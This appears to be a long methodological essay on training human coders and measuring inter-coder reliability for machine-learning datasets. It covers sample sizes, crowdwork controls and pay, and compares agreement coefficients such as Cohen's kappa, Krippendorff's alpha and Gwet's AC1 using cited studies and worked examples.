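The content analysis textbook *Analyzing Media Messages* (Riffe, Lacy and Fico, 2005) describes training as a circular process in which both the coders and the codebook change. Coders first get used to the kind of material they will code, so that they know what to expect and how much concentration the work takes. They then read the codebook together, discuss how to apply it, and practise on items outside the study, first with discussion and later alone. The researcher compares the independent answers, rewrites unclear rules, retrains the coders and gives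 them another batch.

Much of the researcher's work in this phase is deciding whether a disagreement comes from the rule or the coder. With three coders, the researcher can compare three pairs. If Anna and Ben agree on 92% of the practice posts but each agrees with Carla on only 70%, Carla has probably misunderstood something, and the researcher should retrain or replace her. If all three pairs agree on only about 70%, the problem is more likely the rule. With two coders there is only one agreement figure, so the researcher can't tell from it whether the rule or a coder is at fault. This is the main reason Lacy and colleagues prefer three.

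The simplest remedy for a bad rule is to rewrite the definition. If that fails, the researcher can try splitting the category into easier decisions. In a study of defamation in news stories, coders could recognise defamation in general and words that are defamatory on their face, but they could not reliably recognise defamation that depends on context. The researchers therefore stopped asking coders to identify this third kind and defined it as any defamation that was not defamatory on its face. Sometimes no remedy works, as in a study of news about public controversies where coders tried to separate statements of attack from statements of defence. Speakers mixed the two so thoroughly that the coders never reached acceptable agreement.

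Other disagreements come from the coders' backgrounds. One of the textbook's authors was once in a class of students from the United States, Bolivia, Nigeria, France and South Africa who had to code news stories for terrorism. Some saw national liberation where others saw terrorism. Riffe and colleagues say that such differences lengthen training but are not impossible to overcome, and that they may show a need for more careful definitions. For a machine-learning dataset, another possible reading is that the students understood the rule and disagreed about the world. Training that removes this disagreement makes one view the standard, so somebody should at least decide which view to use.

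Training can also give outside coders the unwritten shared rules that hiring them was meant to avoid. Lacy and colleagues observe that coders receive much of their training orally and that their discussions shape the instructions in ways the written codebook may not record. After a month of weekly meetings, hired students may share as many unwritten rules as the study's authors did. The researcher can limit this by writing every decision from a meeting into the codebook before the final test. A stricter check would be to give the finished codebook to someone who attended none of the meetings.

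### Testing on fresh items

Researchers can judge from practice sessions roughly when the coders are ready, but these sessions are a lenient test because coders can excuse their mistakes. Riffe and colleagues give the example "I made that mistake only because I got interrupted by the phone". In a formal test, the coders label the same new items alone, and the researcher counts every disagreement, whatever the excuse.

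The items must be new because coders remember what they decided about the old ones. Lacy and colleagues also want the final test to use material from the study itself. If the coders fail it, they say, the researcher must find other coders to do the recoding, because the original coders can no longer judge the material independently of their earlier decisions. Replacing coders is expensive, and the best way to avoid it is to have them keep practising on other material until their agreement is good.

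Coders must also work independently of one another. In a group, one confident person can sway the rest, and the result then depends on who took part. *Coding a Training Set* adds that coders should use no resources outside the codebook, which would rule out looking up how somebody else labelled a similar case.

Finally, the test items should be a random sample of the material. A researcher who picks them by hand may choose clear examples without noticing, and the agreement figure will then be too high for the data as a whole. If the researcher picks only difficult cases, the figure will be too low. A random sample contains easy and difficult items in roughly their true proportions, and it lets the researcher calculate a margin of error. Yet Lacy and colleagues cite a survey of three leading communication journals from 1985 to 2010, which found that most content analyses had tested reliability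 on neither a random sample nor the full material.

### How many items to double-code

Some methods books recommend double-coding a fixed share of the material, such as 10%. Lacy and colleagues reject this because the precision of a sample depends mostly on its size and very little on the fraction of the whole it represents. A 7% rule would give 35 items from a set of 500, which may be too few, and 700 items from 10,000, which is probably more than the researcher needs.

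Lacy and Riffe proposed an alternative in 1996, which the textbook works through. It treats the test like an opinion poll. The researcher wants to know on what percentage of all the items the coders would agree, and estimates this from a sample. The required number of items, *n*, is

*n* = [(*N* − 1) × *SE*² + *P* × *Q* × *N*] / [(*N* − 1) × *SE*² + *P* × *Q*]

where *N* is the number of items in the whole set, *P* is the expected rate of agreement, *Q* is 1 − *P*, and *SE* is the largest standard error the researcher can accept. The formula is the usual one for the standard error of a percentage, with a correction for sampling from a limited set, solved for the sample size.

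Suppose a researcher has 1,000 news stories, expects coders to agree on 90% of them, and will accept agreement of at least 85%. Riffe and colleagues recommend this gap of five percentage points as a safety margin. Only agreement below 85% would be a problem, so the test is one-sided, and for 95% confidence the margin must cover 1.64 standard errors. The standard error can therefore be at most 0.05 / 1.64, or about 0.03. With *P* × *Q* = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, the formula's numerator is 90.9 and its denominator is 0.989, which gives 92 stories. If the coders then agree on 90% of those 92, the researcher can be 95% confident that they would have agreed on at least 85% of all 1,000.

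The textbook's table for 95% confidence includes these sample sizes. In each column the minimum acceptable agreement is five points below the expected rate.

| Items in the whole set | 85% expected | 90% expected | 95% expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59 | 51 | 36 |
| 250 | 91 | 72 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 92 | 52 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 100 | 54 |

Increasing the dataset from 1,000 items to 10,000 adds only eight items to the sample in the 90% column. This helps in machine learning, where datasets are often large, because testing the coders takes hardly more work for a huge dataset than for a modest one.

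However, the formula applies to raw percentage agreement, which is a poor guide when a category is rare. If 2% of posts are threats, a random sample of 100 contains two on average and has about a 13% chance of containing none. Two coders who answered No to everything would agree perfectly. Lacy and colleagues tell researchers to keep drawing random items until every category occurs in the test sample. One or two threats would satisfy this rule but be too few to show much about how well coders recognise them, and collecting 50 would take about 2,500 posts.

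According to Lacy and colleagues, Krippendorff recommends stratified sampling for rare categories, which means sampling separately from different parts of the material. For the threat code, half of the test posts might come from the results of a crude keyword search and half from the remaining posts. The researcher should then report agreement for each half, because a combined figure would not describe the ordinary stream of posts. Krippendorff also has his own method for choosing the sample size, based on the number of coders, the number of categories, the lowest acceptable alpha and the level of statistical significance. This method seems more natural for a researcher who plans to report alpha, although Lacy and colleagues say there is not yet evidence on which method is better.

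### Drift and fatigue

A coder who passes the test in March may apply different rules by May. *Coding a Training Set* attributes this kind of drift to anything from tiredness to new insights from the material. Someone who has read hundreds of violent posts may stop noticing the milder ones, or may learn to recognise a coded phrase that meant nothing to them at the start. The second change improves the later labels but still leaves the dataset inconsistent.

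Riffe and colleagues suggest limiting the length of each coding session or the number of items per session, and having coders reread the codebook before they begin. To detect drift, the researcher can include items that coders have labelled before. Amber Boydstun, whose coders sorted *New York Times* front pages by topic, included duplicate texts throughout the coding. Lacy and colleagues offer a rough timetable for testing, based on experience. Coders who work less often than every other day should have a stability test after a month. If the work lasts more than two months, even regular coders need a stability test and a second test of agreement with one another.

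Coders need to be compared both with each other and with their own earlier labels, because the standards of coders who talk to each other can shift in the same direction. Two coders may agree as often in May as they did in March even though both have become more lenient. Only a comparison with their own earlier labels would reveal the change.

The order of the items matters too. If coders work through posts by date and gradually become stricter, the labels will show a false rise in threats, and a model may learn to associate the vocabulary of later months with danger. Shuffling the posts spreads the drift evenly over the dates, so it adds noise rather than a trend. Assigning posts to coders at random similarly keeps any one coder's habits from being concentrated in one source or topic.

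### Lumen, a machine-learning project that followed the protocol

In *Lumen*, Shi, Silva and colleagues (2021) built a program that detects influence techniques in texts, such as appeals to authority, claims of scarcity and attempts to assign blame. Their training data came from nearly 3,000 phishing emails, fake and partisan news articles, Russian propaganda advertisements and mainstream news stories. Nine undergraduates marked each technique as present or absent.

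The students first attended a session on the categories and labelled a few texts in a workshop. The team told them to read each text at least twice before coding it. They then independently coded a pretest of 20 texts, discussed the results and had more training, and repeated the cycle with 40 texts. After that they coded the 260 texts of the reliability sample. The team divided the remaining texts equally among the nine students, roughly 300 each, and asked them to spread the work evenly over the coding period to counteract fatigue. The coding took three months.

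The sample was large enough to measure agreement precisely. For a set of this size, Lacy and Riffe's formula gives a sample of about 255 items even at 99% confidence with an expected agreement of 85%. But agreement on the individual techniques ranged from 66% to 99%, and the main coding went ahead despite the low agreement on some of them. A developer who uses the dataset should treat its labels as very uneven in quality.

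Shi and colleagues also don't say whether the 260 texts were a random sample, and they report no later check for drift, which Lacy and colleagues would expect in a three-month project. Only one student labelled each remaining text, so a change in one student's habits could have affected about a ninth of them. Still, Shi and colleagues describe their procedure well enough for a reader to find these gaps. The project also shows that the protocol is feasible for a dataset of a few thousand texts, though without a comparison group of untrained coders we can't tell how much the training improved the labels.

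### Controls in place of training

Crowdwork makes this kind of training hard. Hundreds of people may each label a few dozen items and never return, so researchers can't hold a month of meetings with them. Instead, researchers filter out bad answers and collect several labels for each item.

Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016) used most of the common filters in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*. Workers had to label at least eight of ten test sentences correctly before they could start. About one in ten later sentences was a hidden test with a known answer, and the platform removed workers who scored below 80% on these. Some hidden sentences contained an instruction to choose a particular label, which caught anyone who wasn't reading. Workers received no pay for rejected answers.

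It seems worth giving coders a screening test, but not a very hard one. In earlier experiments, Conway compared having no test with requiring four or five correct answers out of six. Screening substantially improved the results, but the stricter test brought no further improvement, perhaps because it also put off good workers.

Another control is to repeat items, and Geiger and colleagues cite a recommendation to combine this with asking workers to explain each answer briefly, even if nobody reads the explanations. Presumably, having to give a reason discourages careless clicking. Geiger and colleagues also describe a method that gives more items with known answers to workers who get one wrong, then uses the results to estimate who is answering at random.

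These controls identify people who are careless or who have misunderstood the basic task. They do less for borderline cases. Benoit and colleagues used only sentences on which their experts had agreed unanimously as known items, and a worker can get all of those right without having a consistent rule for sentences that divided the experts. In a training meeting, a coder can point out that the codebook doesn't cover some case, and the researcher can add a rule for it. Most crowdworkers have little opportunity to do this. The platform gave workers a brief explanation after a wrong answer to a known item, so they could learn from their mistakes, but only on cases the researcher already considered clear.

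Control items also select for workers who agree with whoever wrote the answers. This is harmless if a wrong answer means that the worker wasn't reading. But if the control items include contested judgements, such as whether a comment is offensive, they may remove attentive workers who hold a different opinion, and the remaining workers will agree with each other more than the public would.

### Crowds and trained coders on political texts

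Benoit and colleagues tested whether a filtered crowd could replace experts in placing political parties on a left-right scale. Coders decided whether each of 18,263 sentences from 18 British party manifestos concerned economic policy, social policy or neither, and then rated its direction on a five-point scale. The experts were political scientists and doctoral students, including several of the paper's authors. The crowd was 1,488 workers in 49 countries, who made 215,107 judgements.

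Six of the experts coded the manifestos of 1987 and 1997, and they were unanimous about the policy area of only about 35% of the sentences. Averaged over whole manifestos, however, their ratings matched independent surveys of political scientists well, with a correlation of 0.91 on economic policy and about 0.8 on social policy. The crowd's averages closely matched the experts', scoring 0.95 for economic policy and 0.84 for social policy on a measure where 1 means that two sets of scores are identical. The crowd also detected Labour's well-known move to the right between 1987 and 1997.

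These results are strong evidence for crowd coding of that kind of quantity. They are weaker evidence for crowd coding of training labels. A manifesto has about 1,000 sentences, so five judgements on each give about 5,000 judgements, whose small errors can cancel out. A classifier learns from individual sentences, and their labels don't benefit from this averaging across the manifesto. Benoit and colleagues warn that shorter documents would probably need more than five judgements per sentence. Even for whole manifestos, it took about 15 crowdworkers per sentence to match the precision of the panel of five or six experts.

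The test also favoured the crowd slightly, because workers could stay only if they agreed with the experts on the known items. The crowd was therefore not fully independent of the experts whose results it reproduced. This selection can't explain all of the agreement, though, because the known items were a small and easy part of the material.

Trained coders have not always done well on similar material. The Manifesto Project's scheme has 56 categories, and a single coder labels nearly every manifesto. In *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011) asked volunteers trained by the project to recode sample texts, then compared the volunteers' labels with one another and with the project's official answers. They concluded that misclassification was "a serious and systemic problem" and recommended a much simpler scheme.

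*Day 3*, a set of lecture slides by one of the three (Benoit, 2011), illustrates the consequences. The project's left-right score is the percentage of right-wing statements in a text minus the percentage of left-wing ones. In one set of results, the official coding gave a manifesto a score of 25.2, clearly on the right, but the median score among the test coders was 5.96, close to the centre.

The slides also show a weakness in how the project had been checking its coders. The project calculated its published reliability figure by comparing the percentage of a training text that a coder put in each category with the percentages in the official version, which one person had coded. Suppose the official version marks 30 of 100 sentences as economic and a new coder marks 30 different ones. The percentages match exactly, even though no sentence is marked as economic in both versions. This test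 would be nearly useless for checking the training data of a model that learns from individual sentences.

The two studies do not show that crowds are better than trained coders, because the crowd chose among three topics while the project's coders chose among 56 categories, and the crowd results were averages of at least five judgements while each trained coder worked alone. Benoit and colleagues say that nobody could write instructions for the 56 categories that a worldwide crowd would understand reliably. The comparison does suggest that training cannot make a scheme reliable if too many of its categories have unclear boundaries, and that simplifying the task may improve agreement more than choosing better coders.

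### Pay and working conditions

Crowdwork is attractive because it is fast and cheap. In a further test, Benoit and colleagues had workers label 7,070 manifesto sentences for their position on immigration. They received 22,228 judgements within five hours for $360. When they repeated the job two months later, it took just over three hours, and the parties' positions correlated at 0.93 with those from the first round. The Lumen students took three months to label fewer than half as many texts, though each text was longer and had many more labels.

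The workers received 15 cents for every ten sentences. To earn the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, they would have to label 483 sentences an hour, or about one every seven and a half seconds without a break. *Coding a Training Set* notes that crowdworkers are independent contractors who often earn less than their local minimum wage, and questions whether the low price should count as an advantage. Students are not always better off, and those who coded for Geiger and colleagues worked for course credit.

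Low pay per item is also a problem for the data because it rewards haste. A worker who stops to think about whether "Somebody should put a bullet in that referee" is a threat loses money. Withholding pay for rejected answers discourages random clicking, but it also means that workers lose pay for correct answers when the answer key is wrong. Paying by the hour would remove the reward for haste, and would suit small teams that the researcher can supervise. A developer who buys labels from a specialist firm may not know how the firm pays its coders, and should ask about this as well as about their training.

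Crowdworkers can now also save time by passing items to a language model. Most of the controls described above would probably not detect this, because a capable model will label clear test sentences correctly, follow a hidden instruction to choose a certain answer, write a plausible explanation and give much the same label when an item returns. The greater danger is that workers' labels will no longer be independent. If five workers consult the same model about a post, their labels may agree because they share its mistakes, and collecting more labels will not average those mistakes away. Researchers who need human judgements may have to go back to smaller groups of coders whom they know, train and pay for their time.

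## Measuring agreement between coders

Suppose Anna and Ben independently apply the threat code to 100 posts and give the same answer on 90 of them. Whether 90% is good depends partly on how common threats are. Both samples below have 90% agreement.

| Balanced sample | Ben: Yes | Ben: No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: Yes | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Anna: No | 5 | 45 | 50 |

| Lopsided sample | Ben: Yes | Ben: No | Total |
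|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: Yes | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Anna: No | 5 | 89 | 94 |

In the balanced sample, each coder marked 50 posts as threats, with 45 in common. In the lopsided sample, each coder marked six, with only one in common. A developer who needs examples of threats could use Anna's labels from the balanced sample, but Ben rejected five of the six threats she found in the lopsided one. Percentage agreement is the same in both samples, so researchers need another measure to distinguish them.

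### The common formula

Coders who ignored the posts would still agree on some of them. If both tossed a coin for each post, they would agree on about half, and with three equally likely categories they would agree on about a third. If both answered No at random 95% of the time and Yes otherwise, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the posts. Artstein and Poesio use the same arithmetic in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* to show that 90% agreement can be slightly worse than chance.

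The best-known coefficients correct for chance in the same way:

coefficient = (*Ao* − *Ae*) / (1 − *Ae*)

*Ao* is the observed agreement and *Ae* is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is how far the observed agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement at the level of chance gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number.

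With two coders, *Ao* is the share of items they label the same way. The coefficients differ in how they estimate *Ae*. In the table, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of items that each coder puts in the first of two categories, and *p* is their average. The figures are for an example from Artstein and Poesio in which two coders sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. One coder labels 30 utterances as statements and the other labels 40, and they agree on 70 utterances. The AC1 figure comes from applying its formula to the same data.

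| Coefficient | Chance agreement with two categories | Value of *Ae* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett's S | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.40 |
| Scott's pi | *p*² + (1 − *p*)² | 0.545 | 0.34 |
| Cohen's kappa | *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) | 0.540 | 0.35 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2*p*(1 − *p*) | 0.455 | 0.45 |

Bennett and colleagues proposed S in 1954. It treats all categories as equally likely, so chance agreement is one divided by the number of categories. A researcher can therefore raise S by adding categories that nobody uses. If the form for the utterances had offered ten categories instead of two, S would have been 0.67 with the same labels.

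Scott's pi (1955) estimates how common each category is by pooling both coders' labels, assuming that a randomly chosen coder would use the categories in those proportions. Cohen's kappa (1960) keeps the two coders' proportions separate. If those proportions differ, kappa's estimate of chance agreement is lower than pi's, so kappa is a little higher.

Hayes and Krippendorff regard this as a defect, because a systematic difference between coders is evidence of unreliability and should not raise the score. Artstein and Poesio see a use for it. They compare the coders to two stock analysts, an optimist who usually recommends buying and a pessimist who usually recommends selling. The two seldom agree, so their advice isn't very reproducible, but when both recommend the same share, an investor has more reason to trust them than if they thought alike. Artstein and Poesio conclude that researchers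 should use pi or alpha to test whether other coders could reproduce the labels. The choice between pi and kappa rarely matters much in practice. Artstein and Poesio had to experiment a lot to find an example in which the two fell on opposite sides of 0.80, and even then the values were 0.7995 for pi and 0.8013 for kappa.

AC1, developed by the statistician Kilem Gwet, instead assumes that coders agree by chance only when they guess. Two people guessing between two categories agree half the time. Gwet estimates how much guessing there was from how evenly the labels are spread, dividing *p*(1 − *p*) by its maximum of 1/4, where *p* is the share of labels in one category. Multiplying this estimate by one half gives the expected chance agreement, 2*p*(1 − *p*). When nearly all the labels are the same, the formula implies that the coders hardly guessed, so AC1 subtracts very little for chance.

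Fleiss's kappa (1971) extends the method to three or more coders by counting pairs. If two of three coders call an utterance a statement and the third calls it a request, one of the three possible pairs agrees, and the utterance scores 0.33. *Ao* is the average of these scores. The chance term pools all the coders' labels, so Fleiss's kappa is a version of Scott's pi, despite its name. Papers that report "kappa" for several coders often use this coefficient, and they should specify which one they used.

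### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha is based on disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − *Do* / *De*

For yes-or-no labels from two coders, the observed disagreement *Do* is the share of posts on which the coders differ, which is 0.10 in both of Anna and Ben's samples. The expected disagreement *De* is the probability that two labels differ when drawn at random from all 200 labels in a sample, without returning the first. The balanced sample has 100 Yes and 100 No labels, so *De* is 2 × 100 × 100 / (200 × 199), or 0.5025, and alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.5025 = 0.80. The lopsided sample has 12 Yes and 188 No labels, so *De* is 0.1134 and alpha is 0.12.

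This is the same calculation as for Scott's pi, except that the first label is not returned to the bag. Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, cite Gwet's finding that alpha exceeds pi by (1 − pi)/2*n*, where *n* is the number of items. They object that alpha therefore falls as the sample grows, which penalises researchers for testing more items. Alpha does fall, but the effect is tiny. With 25 items and a pi of 0.5, alpha exceeds pi by 0.01.

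Alpha is more useful than pi when some labels are missing. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) works through a case in which four coders label 12 items but leave seven of the 48 cells blank. The calculation pairs the labels within each item and weights the pairs so that every label counts once. An item with three labels has six ordered pairs, and each pair gets a weight of one half. One item has only one label, which cannot form a pair, so the calculation uses the other 40 labels.

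Giving different coders different parts of the reliability sample suits crowdwork, where each worker labels only part of the material. But experts disagree about the practice. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2004), in *A Call for Standardization in Content Analysis Reliability*, note that some specialists warn against it, while Krippendorff encourages it if there is enough overlap. Lombard and colleagues knew of no agreed minimum for the overlap.

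Alpha can also account for the size of a disagreement. Kappa and pi count a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 2 the same as one between 1 and 5, although Cohen later devised a weighted kappa for two coders. Alpha multiplies each disagreement by a squared distance. On an interval scale, where the steps are equal, a difference of two points counts four times as much as a difference of one. On an ordinal scale, where only the order is certain, the distance between two ranks depends on how many labels fall between them. In Krippendorff's example with the missing labels, alpha is 0.74 if the five values are treated as names, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as points on an interval scale.

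A researcher must therefore choose the distance based on what the labels mean, before seeing which choice gives the best figure. This is hard when the labels have no natural distance between them. Artstein and Poesio give the example of a dialogue scheme with the categories "statement", "request for information" and "check", which falls between the other two. Counting confusions with "check" as half a disagreement, a weight that is a matter of opinion, raises alpha from about 0.80 to 0.82.

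### Rare categories

The coefficients for Anna and Ben's two samples are as follows:

| Measure | Balanced sample | Lopsided sample |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| S | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pi and kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Alpha | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the balanced sample, all the methods estimate chance agreement at about one half, so they give the same result. In the lopsided sample, kappa's chance term is 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887. The coders' agreement exceeds chance by 0.013 out of a possible 0.113, so kappa is 0.11. AC1's chance term is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113, so it subtracts much less than kappa does.

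Kappa can be very low when agreement is very high, which some writers call a paradox. Artstein and Poesio think the low figure is justified, because a reliable coder must be able to tell the categories apart. They show that when one of two categories is rare, kappa is close to the share of one coder's rare labels that the other coder confirms. Ben confirmed one of the six posts Anna labelled as threats, a share of 0.17, and a small correction lowers this to 0.11. Kappa and alpha are low here because the coders could hardly agree on which posts were threats.

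The AC1 of 0.89 reflects the coders' agreement on the 89 harmless posts, and the threats barely affect it. If both coders had marked No for the one post they both marked as a threat, they would have agreed on no threats, and kappa would be −0.05. AC1 would rise slightly but still round to 0.89.

Kappa and AC1 can also differ widely on real data. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) had pairs of clinicians diagnose personality disorders in 67 patients. One pair agreed that seven of eight patients did not have avoidant personality disorder and disagreed about the eighth. Agreement was 88%, kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.86. Wongpakaran and colleagues, who include Gwet, prefer AC1 because it stays close to the percentage agreement and varies less with how common a disorder is. But the two clinicians never agreed that a patient had the disorder, so there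 is no evidence that they could recognise it. An AC1 of 0.86 is therefore far too reassuring, although a kappa of 0 is harsh for one disagreement.

If both coders answer No to everything, kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Wongpakaran and colleagues nevertheless list a kappa of 1 for two clinicians who agreed that none of their 19 patients had narcissistic personality disorder. Leaving the entry blank would have been better, because those patients don't test whether the clinicians can spot the disorder.

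Whether a low coefficient matters depends on what the labels are for. Lombard and colleagues had variables that hardly varied, and concluded only that the characteristics were rare, which high raw agreement supports reasonably well. A developer training a model to find threats needs to know which posts contain them, and Anna and Ben's lopsided labels are poor for that purpose. Geiger and colleagues, whose answers were also lopsided, advise against relying on alpha for their own data.

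### Five criteria and an interval

By 1988, one review could compare 43 agreement measures for unordered categories alone. Hayes and Krippendorff hoped to end the confusion with five criteria for a good measure:

1. It assesses agreement among two or more coders who work separately, and it does not depend on how many there are or on which coder gave which label.
2. It depends on the categories the coders actually used, and adding unused ones to the form does not change it.
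3. Its scale has at least two points with a clear meaning. Normally 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means that the labels have no statistical relation to the items.
4. It suits the type of scale, so it uses the order of the categories or the distances between them only where these exist.
5. Researchers know, or can compute, how much it varies from sample to sample.

Percentage agreement does badly on the five criteria because agreement is harder to reach with more categories and 0% has no useful meaning, since two independent coders would hardly ever disagree on every item. S changes when unused categories are added. Pi and Fleiss's kappa have a suitable zero point but cannot handle ordered scales. The zero point of Cohen's kappa depends on the habits of the two coders. Hayes and Krippendorff find that only alpha meets all five criteria, but this is weaker evidence for alpha because Krippendorff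 invented it and helped choose the criteria. Most of the criteria are hard to object to, though critics dispute the meaning given to zero.

Their worked example shows why the type of scale and the sampling error both matter. Five coders rated how 40 newspaper articles presented a politician challenging an incumbent, from 0 for a sure loser to 3 for a likely winner. Not every coder rated every article, so there were 159 ratings. Alpha is 0.76 when the ratings are treated as ranks, but only 0.48 when they are treated as unordered categories. The gap arises because most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings, which the unordered version counts as complete disagreement.

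The 40 articles were a random sample, and another 40 would have given a somewhat different alpha. Krippendorff (2006), in *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff’s Alpha*, recommends estimating this variation by bootstrapping, because reliability data are often small, irregular and incomplete, and there is no theoretical distribution to rely on. Bootstrapping repeatedly draws random pairs from the coders' ratings and recalculates alpha each time. In the example, 10,000 repetitions gave a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The estimated probability that the true alpha was below 0.80 was about 95%, and that it was below 0.70, about 1%.

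For Anna and Ben, the usual large-sample formula for kappa gives a 95% interval of about 0.68 to 0.92 in the balanced sample. In the lopsided sample, the interval is about −0.18 to 0.41, and it is rough because the coders labeled so few posts as threats. If they had agreed that two of the ten disputed posts were threats, kappa would have risen from 0.11 to 0.39.

Instead of a confidence interval, some papers report that their agreement was significantly better than chance. This is a very weak claim, which Cohen himself called trivial because researchers need coders who agree almost perfectly. A confidence interval is more informative because it shows whether the true value could be below the minimum the project needs. Free software can calculate it, including the package described in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff’s Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022).

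### Where the thresholds come from

The thresholds of 0.80 and 0.67 used in computational linguistics come from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook. According to Artstein and Poesio, they reached the field through an influential 1996 article by Carletta. She reported that content analysts regard values above 0.8 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. Krippendorff himself had been much more cautious about the lower limit. By 2004 he was calling even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". Statistics How To's *Krippendorff’s Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes another passage from that year, in which he calls 0.667 "the lowest conceivable limit" for tentative conclusions.

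Medical researchers are often more lenient and use verbal bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Others have drawn the lines elsewhere, as this comparison based on Wongpakaran and colleagues shows:

| Coefficient | Landis and Koch | Altman | Fleiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor | Poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate | Intermediate to good |
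| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good | Intermediate to good, or excellent above 0.75 |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect | Very good | Excellent |

Landis and Koch would call a coefficient of 0.78 "substantial" and Fleiss would call it "excellent", but under Krippendorff's rule it supports only tentative conclusions. None of these cutoffs follows from the mathematics. Artstein and Poesio write that deciding what counts as adequate agreement is "little more than a black art", and that a decade of experience in their field had not settled the question.

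The same threshold also requires higher raw agreement when one category is rare. With two equally common categories, coders reach a kappa of 0.80 if they agree on 90% of the items. If each coder marks 6% of posts as threats, they have to agree on nearly 98%. It seems better to set the minimum according to how much harm a mistake would do. A rough survey of newspaper topics can tolerate more disagreement than a tool that reports people to the police.

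### An experiment with known answers

Kappa and alpha have been the standard choices for decades, but complaints about their behaviour have grown since 2013. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) suggests that the near consensus on using them may be ending. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) present the most direct evidence against them in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*.

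More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew every correct answer. They matched the judgements into 9,950 pairs and used these to build 384 artificial rating sessions, each with 100 pairs of judgements by two raters. The sessions varied in the number of categories (two, four, six or eight), the split of correct answers (even, 75 to 25, or 99 to 1) and difficulty. The longest bar was eight pixels longer than the next in the easiest sessions and one pixel longer in the hardest.

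Zhao and colleagues estimated how often raters agreed by luck from how often they agreed on a wrong answer. Nearly all guesses were between the two longest bars, so two raters who guessed and happened to agree were as likely to agree on the wrong bar as on the right one. Lucky agreements should therefore be about twice as common as agreements on a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues subtracted this estimate from the observed agreement and called the remainder the true reliability.

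The r² figures below show how much of the variation in true reliability each measure accounts for. A measure can track that variation closely and still be consistently too high or too low, so the table also gives the average size of the error.

| Measure | r² with true reliability | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| AC1 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| S | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Pi, kappa and alpha | 0.31 | 0.32 to 0.33 |

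Percentage agreement predicted true reliability best, and pi, kappa and alpha predicted it worst. True reliability averaged 0.56, but these three coefficients averaged only 0.24. Their estimates of chance agreement averaged about 57%, while raters actually agreed by chance only 13% of the time. Chance agreement rose from 2% in the easiest sessions to 38% in the hardest, and none of the formulas accounted for difficulty. When the correct answers went from an even split to a 99-to-1 split, the three coefficients fell from about 0.37 to 0.04, while true reliability stayed at about 0.55.

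These results are good evidence that kappa's chance term does not measure how often coders guess. The ranking of the measures is less certain, because Zhao and colleagues' definition of true reliability favours percentage agreement. They define it as percentage agreement minus the agreement due to luck, which is usually small, whereas the other coefficients also divide by one minus the chance term. With the experiment's averages of 68.5% agreement and 13% luck, their definition gives a reliability of 0.555, but the formula the other coefficients share gives 0.64, even when its chance term is exactly 13%.

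### Krippendorff's replies

Krippendorff had answered earlier versions of this criticism in *Reliability in Content Analysis* (2004), his response to Lombard and colleagues' survey of 200 content analyses. Part of the dispute was about labels that hardly vary. Lombard and colleagues quote his warning that such data could come from broken instruments, from coders who fell asleep, or from coders who agreed on their answers in advance. They replied that two of them had done the coding, so they knew that none of this had happened. Someone who sees only the finished dataset usually can't tell whether the coders looked carefully and found nothing or never looked.

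Feng and Zhao report several later replies and argue against them. Krippendorff defined reliability as the ability to rely on data, and said the difficulty of the coding was irrelevant to it. Feng and Zhao think reliability is mainly about whether coders can give consistent results, so difficulty is central to it. Krippendorff also argued that a reliability test needs enough variation in the data. They answer that high agreement still occurs with low alpha even in data that pass his own test for sufficient variation.

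In the formulas above, AC1's chance term with two categories is one minus pi's, so it equals the expected disagreement under pi. Krippendorff objected that AC1 is therefore not a chance-corrected coefficient unless expected agreement and expected disagreement are equal. Feng and Zhao reply that AC1's chance term estimates guessing and rises with difficulty, as it should. In the later bar experiment, though, the term had almost no relation to difficulty.

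Much of the disagreement is about whether reliability is a property of the coders or of the data. Suppose two coders each label 80% of posts correctly, whatever the category, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 68% of the posts. If half the posts are threats, kappa is 0.36. If one post in 100 is a threat, kappa is 0.02. These figures are close to the averages that Zhao and colleagues found in their even and most lopsided sessions. The coders are equally skilled in both cases, so it is understandable that Zhao and colleagues regard the drop in kappa as an error. But when threats are that rare, each coder will mark about 21 posts in 100 as threats, and at most one of those will be a threat, so a kappa of 0.02 is a reasonable indication that the labels are a poor way to find threats.

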